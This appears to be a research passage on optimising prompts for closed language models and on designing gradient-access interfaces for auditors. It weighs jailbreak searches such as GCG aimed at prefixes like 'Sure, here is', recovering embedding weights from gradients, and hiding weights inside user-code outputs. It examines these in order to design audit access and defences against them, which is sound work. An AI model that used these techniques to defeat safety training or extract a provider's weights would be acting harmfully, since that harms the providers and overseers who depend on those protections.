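In *Elicitation without Backpropagation*, Baker, Pathak and colleagues (2026) replace the gradient through the network with an assumption about how the model uses its prompt. They treat the model as a mixture of simpler predictors. Under this assumption, the prompt is evidence about which predictor fits, and the model continues the text accordingly.

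Suppose a model has learned from sequences of coin flips, where half the coins land heads 20% of the time and the other half 80%. After six heads, the 80% coin is 0.8⁶ / 0.2⁶ = 4,096 times as likely as the other, so the model will predict mostly heads. To make the model produce heads, one can look for a prompt that the 80% coin is more likely to produce, without calculating how the network processes each token.

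The method first identifies the predictors the model contains. The model generates 5,000 sequences of 2,000 tokens each without a prompt, and the token frequencies in each sequence reveal one predictor. The method then adjusts the probabilities of the prompt's tokens to give more weight to predictors that produce the desired output. This step uses a gradient, but calculates it from the saved samples without further calls to the model. The same samples can be reused for any number of objectives. Finally, the method converts the probabilities into an actual prompt.

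Baker and colleagues compared this with GCG on two small transformers, each with a vocabulary of two tokens. One was trained on independent coin flips and the other on sequences in which each token depends on the one before. The objectives concerned the next four tokens, and the results were mixed.

There are only 64 possible six-token prompts, so the best one is known. On the second transformer, the new method usually found one of the top three prompts for matching a target distribution, while GCG's prompts ranked between fifth and sixteenth on average. With 50-token prompts, the new method still did better on most targets of this kind. But when the goal was to produce a correctly balanced sequence of brackets, GCG's prompts succeeded 61% of the time and the new method's about 2%. On the coin-flip model, GCG was equal or better in most of the longer tests.

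Using this on a closed model would require more than access to samples. The 10 million tokens are affordable for many purposes, but a user can't sample from a chatbot without a prompt, because it has hidden instructions. More importantly, token frequencies, which completely describe a biased coin, describe a language model's possible ways of writing very poorly. Baker and colleagues say that real transformers fit their assumption loosely at best. Until someone finds a workable description of the predictors inside a large model, the method can't turn that model's samples into a prompt for it.

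## What should a research interface expose, and what would it give away?

Every substitute for a closed model's gradient is less accurate than the real one or takes many more calls. A provider could supply the real gradient without releasing any weights. How it does so affects which methods researchers can run and how much they learn about the model.

### Four possible replies

For a 20-token prompt and a model with a width of 4,096 and a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens, close to Llama-3.1-8B, one backward pass gives the provider an embedding gradient at each of the 20 positions. The provider could send these gradients to the user unchanged, multiply them by the embedding matrix E and send the one-hot gradients, or send only the IDs of the 256 best tokens at each position. It could also let users run their own code next to the model and return only what the code saves.

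| Option | What it supports | Size of reply | What it reveals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding gradients | Soft prompts, and GCG for a user who has E | 81,920 numbers | The model's width |
| One-hot gradients | GCG and searches for text that activates a feature | 2.56 million numbers | The width, and E in unknown coordinates |
| Shortlist of 256 tokens per position | The same searches, with the provider's ranking | 5,120 token numbers | Which tokens score best |
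| User code beside the model | All of these, and prefix tuning | Anything from one number upwards | Whatever the code may return |

The size of the reply would hardly slow the search, because exact scoring takes hours at ordinary call limits. With 16-bit values, 500 steps of GCG would require 2.6 gigabytes of one-hot gradients, which would transfer in 43 seconds at 60 megabytes per second.

The replies differ much more in what they reveal. The number of entries in an embedding gradient equals the model's width, a figure that Carlini and colleagues withheld for two of OpenAI's models. But nobody can read a token's row of the embedding matrix E directly from the gradient g.

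One-hot gradients would give away more. Even without g, about 205 calls with a 20-token prompt would reveal all of E, up to an unknown change of coordinates. A default GCG run makes 500 calls, so a single run would probably be enough. With these dimensions, E has 524 million numbers, about 6.5% of an 8-billion-weight model. The transformer layers would stay hidden, so some providers might accept the disclosure.

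A shortlist gives away far less. Choosing 256 tokens out of 128,000 reveals at most 2,660 bits, or about 53,000 bits for 20 positions. An exact copy of E with 16-bit entries contains 8.4 billion bits. Even if every shortlist revealed as much as possible, an exact copy would take about 158,000 calls, equivalent to 315 GCG runs, although a rough copy would take fewer. The provider should also sort each shortlist by token number instead of by score. GCG picks from the list with equal probability, so it doesn't need the ranking, which would reveal nearly 1,700 more bits per position.

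With a shortlist, the provider chooses the ranking rule, so a researcher couldn't test a direction-first ranking or the altered gradients that did much better than the true gradient in experiments by Li, Guo and colleagues. User code would allow both. It could even run a whole GCG search on the provider's machine and return only the final 20 tokens and their loss. Without restrictions, though, the same code could return E or any other weights.

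### What else the interface needs

A gradient function is of little use without a few companions, which differ between methods.

| Function | Soft-prompt tuning | GCG | Search for feature-activating text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Custom objective | Log-probability of an answer, with a weight for each token | Log-probability of a target text | Strength of a direction, minus a fluency penalty |
| Embedding injection | For training and all later use | Not needed | Not needed |
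| Batched exact scoring | Optional | 512 prompts per step by default | 256 prompts per step in EPO |
| Fixed model version | As long as the prompt is in use | During the search | During the search and any follow-up tests |

Batching can save computation as well as the overhead of separate calls, because the candidates share the text before the tokens being searched. Suppose 2,000 tokens of fixed instructions precede the 20 search tokens and a 10-token target. Scoring 512 candidates separately requires processing 512 × 2,030 tokens, or about 1.04 million, at every step. If the provider's software processes the instructions once and reuses the results, the total falls to about 17,400.

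The custom objective is harder to specify for features than for target texts, because the user has to give a direction inside a model whose activations they may not see. The provider could instead compute the direction from the model's activations on texts the user uploads, some that show a trait and some that don't, and store it under a name. *Structured Access for Third-Party Research on Frontier AI Models* (Bucknall and Trager, 2023) makes the similar point that a researcher can train probes on a model's activations without seeing the exact values.

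A fixed product name does not guarantee a fixed version of the model. If the gradient comes from one copy and the exact scores come from a compressed copy with less precise weights, the shortlist and the scores are based on slightly different functions. Exact scoring would still choose the best shortlisted candidate for the compressed copy, but the shortlist might be worse. The simplest solution is for each request to name the exact version and for the provider to keep that version available.

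### Where access proposals put input gradients

Several groups have proposed what outside researchers and auditors should be able to do with closed models. None of the three proposals discussed here treats the input gradient as a separate kind of access.

Bucknall and Trager examined 66 safety papers and interviewed 12 AI researchers. Their list of access types includes inspecting gradients, which they define with respect to the model's weights. It lists viewing embeddings and changing them as separate entries, so no entry covers the gradient with respect to an embedding.

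For an 8-billion-weight model, the gradient with respect to the weights has 8 billion numbers, nearly 100,000 times as many as the input gradients for 20 tokens. In a model with separate input and output tables, a token's row in E's gradient is the sum of g over all the positions where that token occurs. If no token occurs twice, these rows are the input gradients, so the weight gradient contains them. A provider that refused to release weight gradients because they reveal too much could still offer this small part of them.

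Bucknall and Trager leave gradients out of their core recommendations, which are information about the model, output logits with a choice of sampling methods, stable versions, fine-tuning, and families of related models. The omission reflects the research they reviewed. They found that robustness research, including work on resistance to adversarial prompts, relied on gradients, but only seven of the 66 papers were on this topic. They also collected the papers in April 2023, a few months before GCG appeared. One interviewee said that all current interpretability techniques were based on activations.

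An interface that followed their recommendations could still support some token search. Their logits category includes scoring, which lets the user name a token and see its probability. Scoring and a stable model version are enough to run a search that proposes tokens at random, which works on easy tasks.

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell et al., 2024) sorts audit methods by the access they need. Black-box access means sending inputs and seeing outputs. Grey-box access adds some internal information, such as input embeddings, activations or probabilities, and white-box access has no restrictions. Gradient-based attacks require white-box access or "de facto white-box" access, where an interface runs any procedure the auditor chooses but doesn't let them copy the weights. The option of running user code beside the model fits this description.

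More recently, Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, define three access levels for outside evaluators and also reserve gradients for the highest. The lowest level is black-box access. The middle level includes log-probabilities, input embeddings, activations and fine-tuning on the evaluator's own data. Besides gradients, the highest level includes permission to change the model's internal states and to fine-tune with a custom loss.

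This order ranks access by how deep into the model it goes, but deeper access does not always give away more. A user who can view input embeddings can collect nearly all of E from a few long prompts, whereas a user who receives only g learns the width and some slopes. Charnock and colleagues' middle level therefore gives away more than a gradient function would. If input gradients were a separate item, a provider could offer them, or a shortlist derived from them, without everything else in the highest level.

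### A working system for open models

Researchers can already get input gradients from a remote server if the model's weights are public. *NNsight and NDIF* (Fiotto-Kaufman, Loftus and colleagues, 2024) describes two tools for this. NNsight is a Python library for reading and changing a model's internal values. NDIF, the National Deep Inference Fabric, is a shared computing service that runs NNsight experiments on large models.

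The user writes ordinary code that refers to values inside the model, such as the output of layer 16, and marks the results to keep. NNsight records the operations as a graph instead of running them immediately, then sends the graph to NDIF, where a copy of the model is already in memory. The server inserts the user's operations between the model's steps, runs everything, and sends back only the marked values.

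The documentation for NNsight, whose version 0.8.4 came out in November 2026, includes a short example that runs a backward pass and saves the gradient with respect to a layer's output. The same method gives g when the layer is the embedding layer. A user could also multiply g by E on the server, keep the 256 best tokens at each position, and score a batch of candidates. NNsight also supports training loops, so users can train soft prompts with it.

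Running the user's code on the server that hosts the model saves time when an experiment changes the model's internal values. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues compared NDIF with Petals, which spreads a model over volunteers' computers. In Petals, the user's computer looks up the token embeddings and sends them to the servers, so the service accepts vectors as input. But to change a value in a middle layer, Petals has to send the internal vectors to the user's computer and receive them back. NDIF was much faster at this kind of experiment because its server made the change and returned only a final score. On ordinary runs, the two were about equally fast.

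The service also makes large models easier to work with. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues looked at 184 interpretability papers and found that 60.6% of those published since February 2023 used models that scored below 40% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. They suspect that the effort of running more capable models was part of the reason, since open ones were available. NDIF hosts several sizes of Llama 3.1 as well as DeepSeek-R1 models, and gives out free access keys. According to NDIF's *The Fabric*, users of its publicly funded hardware need a US affiliation or a collaborator who has one.

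NDIF does not host closed models, but Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues argue that companies could adopt the system while keeping their weights secret. This is plausible for the basic design, in which the server receives the user's code as a list of known operations that it can inspect. The system would still need changes, because the project page lists access to model parameters as a feature. Users work on a copy, which prevents them from damaging the shared model but not from stealing its weights. NDIF's experience with public weights shows that many researchers can share one model safely, but it doesn't show that the system can keep weights secret from them.

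At least one closed provider has built a similar interface for its own staff. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues describe Garçon, an internal Anthropic system that lets researchers inspect and modify large models on a remote cluster. Because Garçon runs arbitrary code, users can't safely share a model, so each needs a separate copy. Offering such a system to outside users would be expensive and risky.

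### What closed providers offer and what the EU asks for

The public services for ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini give only black-box access, as NDIF notes. Evaluators who test a model before its release sometimes get more, such as a version without safety training or a view of the model's reasoning. But according to Charnock and colleagues, these evaluators are often restricted to black-box access and have only days for the work. Apollo Research and the UK's AI Security Institute had less than a week to test Claude Sonnet 4.5.

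Such a short period would limit gradient methods even if the provider allowed them. At 10 exact scores a minute, a default GCG run would take more than a week, though it would fit within the 20 business days that the EU's Code of Practice describes as appropriate for most evaluations.

Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) report in *Frontier AI Auditing* that developers usually grant non-public access through individually negotiated contracts and rarely publish the terms, so an evaluator may already receive input gradients without outsiders knowing. They propose four levels of assurance for audits and place the best current practice at the lowest. They recommend deeper access to internals for the second level and consider the top two not yet technically or organisationally feasible.

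The EU has the most detailed rules. Its AI Act places obligations on developers of general-purpose models, who can show compliance by following the voluntary Code of Practice or in other ways. The European Commission explains that the Code's safety chapter applies only to the small number of companies with the most advanced models.

Companies that sign this chapter must have independent outside evaluators test their models. According to a wiki article, *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, a company is exempt if its model is similarly safe to one that has already met the requirements, or if it can't find a qualified evaluator. The *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) defines independent evaluators as those who have no financial, operational or management dependence on the company and are free to reach their own conclusions.

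The requirement for access is much looser. Charnock and colleagues note that the Code asks for "appropriate" access without explaining whether this means best practice, the state of the art or something more innovative in practice. They match these three standards to their own access levels, so gradients would count as "more innovative" and black-box access could be enough for best practice. Their interpretation is unofficial, and they expect the standards to change. If they are right, a company can follow the Code without giving evaluators any gradients.

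The Commission can also request access to models itself as part of its power to enforce the rules, which begins on 2 August 2026 according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). Regulators and contracted evaluators are much better placed to obtain gradients than ordinary researchers, who have no route to them through the Code or the providers' public services.

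### Copying a model from its gradients

Providers have good reason to be careful with gradients, which can make a model easier to copy. The effect is clearest in a linear model, whose output is w · x. Each output gives one equation, so finding a w with 4,096 entries takes 4,096 queries. The gradient with respect to x is w itself, so one gradient query reveals the whole model.

Simple neural networks have a similar weakness. Consider a network with two hidden units:

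f(x) = 3 max(0, x₁ − 1) + max(0, x₁ + x₂)

At (0, 1), only the second unit is active, and the gradient is (1, 1). At (2, 1), both are active, and the gradient is (4, 1). The difference, (3, 0), gives the direction and strength of the first unit. Checking gradients along the line between the points also shows that the gradient jumps at x₁ = 1, which is the unit's threshold. The outputs at the two points, 1 and 6, don't directly show the unit's direction, strength or threshold.

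Milli and colleagues analysed this kind of reconstruction in 2018 for networks with one hidden layer. Charnock and colleagues cite the result as a reason to fear that evaluators with access to activations and gradients could recover a model's parameters. But the result doesn't apply directly to transformers. Attention and normalisation make the gradient change continuously as the input moves, so there are no regions of constant gradient separated by jumps. The method also needs inputs at freely chosen points, and a user who can send only text can't move along a line between two tokens. Embedding injection would remove that second obstacle, so exposing it together with g creates a greater risk of copying than exposing g alone.

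The established results for transformers are narrower. Charnock and colleagues also cite an attack by Carlini and colleagues that recovered the output layers of two closed models. It used log-probabilities and token biases, not gradients, so it supports caution about the middle access level more than about the highest.

Copying a model's behaviour is a separate problem. Bucknall and Trager note that a developer can train a weaker model on the outputs of a stronger one, so even ordinary access helps imitators. Gradients could add to the training signal. One-hot gradients would be the most convenient form, because a copy with the same tokenizer would have gradients with the same 128,000 entries, whatever its width, and could be trained to match them. It is uncertain how much this would help someone copying a large transformer, since they can already collect billions of tokens of output.

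### The same function for auditors and attackers

The other main risk is misuse. GCG became known as a way to overcome safety training, and a function that lets it run on a closed model would help an attacker as much as an auditor.

Attackers would gain the most from a closed model's gradients where their other methods work worst. Casper and colleagues report that several of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2 came from searches on open models. Attackers therefore don't depend on the target's own gradients. But open models often rely on different words from closed ones, so the target's gradients would make the search more reliable. This is a strong argument against offering gradients to every customer, and a much weaker one against offering them to a few known evaluators.

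Checking the optimisation objective would not separate attackers from evaluators. Many attacks aim for the first words of a cooperative answer, such as "Sure, here is", which contain nothing harmful. A filter that blocked openly dangerous targets would mostly stop evaluators, who sometimes need to test for those outputs.

Casper and colleagues argue that auditors need gradient-based attacks because these attacks find failures that other methods miss. People and language models tend to write readable test prompts, while gradient searches find prompts that look like gibberish. Casper and colleagues think black-box searches would be very unlikely to find such prompts. Rando and Vaiter's random search found garbled prompts without a gradient, which is evidence against the broadest version of this claim. However, it needed exact losses, which most closed services don't return, and random search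 did poorly on the harder targets in *Claudini*.

Soft prompts can also help evaluators with elicitation, which the Code of Practice defines as work to bring out a model's abilities so that evaluators can measure their full range. A trained soft prompt often brings out more than written instructions do, so it can help estimate what a skilled user might achieve. If trained soft prompts fail to produce some behaviour, that is better evidence of safety than the failure of a few hundred written prompts.

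A positive result is harder to interpret. The vectors may not match any text, so ordinary users might have no way to trigger the behaviour. The vectors can also carry information themselves, as Tarasov and colleagues showed by storing more than 1,400 tokens of a book in one vector. An evaluator who trains a soft prompt on dangerous instructions may therefore just be reading back what the training put there. To show that the model already had the knowledge, the evaluator should train on some questions and test on others whose answers aren't in the training data.

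Better access can also show that a model is less dangerous than it seemed. Charnock and colleagues expect it to reduce false alarms as well as missed risks, because evaluators with more time and context can repeat doubtful tests.

### Limiting what gets out

Even if the provider keeps the weights on its own servers, the interface's outputs may reveal them. Casper and colleagues point out that sharing a few weights may be harmless, but sharing the product of weights and activations may allow someone to reconstruct the weights. Similarly, if the interface returns both the one-hot gradient and g, a user can recover E exactly.

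Call limits work much better for shortlists than for one-hot gradients. With one-hot gradients, reconstructing E takes fewer calls than one legitimate GCG run, so any limit that allows the search also allows the reconstruction. With shortlists, a limit of a few thousand calls would allow several searches and stay far below the 158,000 calls needed for an exact copy.

The provider could also add random noise to the gradients, because GCG tolerates rough ones. If the noise is as strong as the signal, the noisy scores still have a correlation of about 0.7 with the true ones. Under simple assumptions, someone who combines n noisy gradients recovers E with a relative error of about √(d/n). Reducing the error to 10% would take about 410,000 gradients, or 20,500 calls instead of 205. The provider would have to return the same noise each time a prompt is repeated, or users could average it away.

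User code needs limits on its output. If the code may return only 5,120 token IDs per call, and each can encode almost 17 bits, a dishonest user could disguise about 5,400 weights as a shortlist of tokens. Copying 8 billion weights this way would take about 1.5 million calls, which a provider would notice. But a short secret, such as the number of layers or the text of a system prompt, would fit in one reply.

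Casper and colleagues describe a way to check the code before it runs on the real model. Auditors get full access to a mock model and mock data, develop their tests there, and submit the finished code to the provider. This suits token search, because an open model can serve as the mock. It is less suitable for exploratory work on features, where each experiment depends on what the last one found inside the real model. Technical tools that would protect both sides automatically are less mature. Charnock and colleagues note that secure enclaves, which run code in a protected area of a processor, still require all parties to be online at once, and that such tools need to handle large computations more efficiently.

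The remaining safeguards depend on people. Charnock and colleagues suggest temporary accounts that expire automatically, logs of every operation, and non-disclosure agreements. Casper and colleagues add secure rooms at the developer's offices, where auditors could work with the full model. They compare this to the International Atomic Energy Agency's use of more than 300 inspectors to visit nuclear facilities. Site visits make large leaks harder, but they are expensive. Charnock and colleagues warn that even simpler arrangements take staff time that companies may not have.

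Bucknall and Trager would give the most sensitive access only to the most trusted researchers and have a board separate from the company's own research decide on each project. They acknowledge that fair criteria for who qualifies would be hard to set. Confidentiality would also restrict what researchers could publish. Someone who used GCG on a closed model might be allowed to report that it succeeded in 300 steps but not to publish the prompt, and other researchers could not check the result without the same access.
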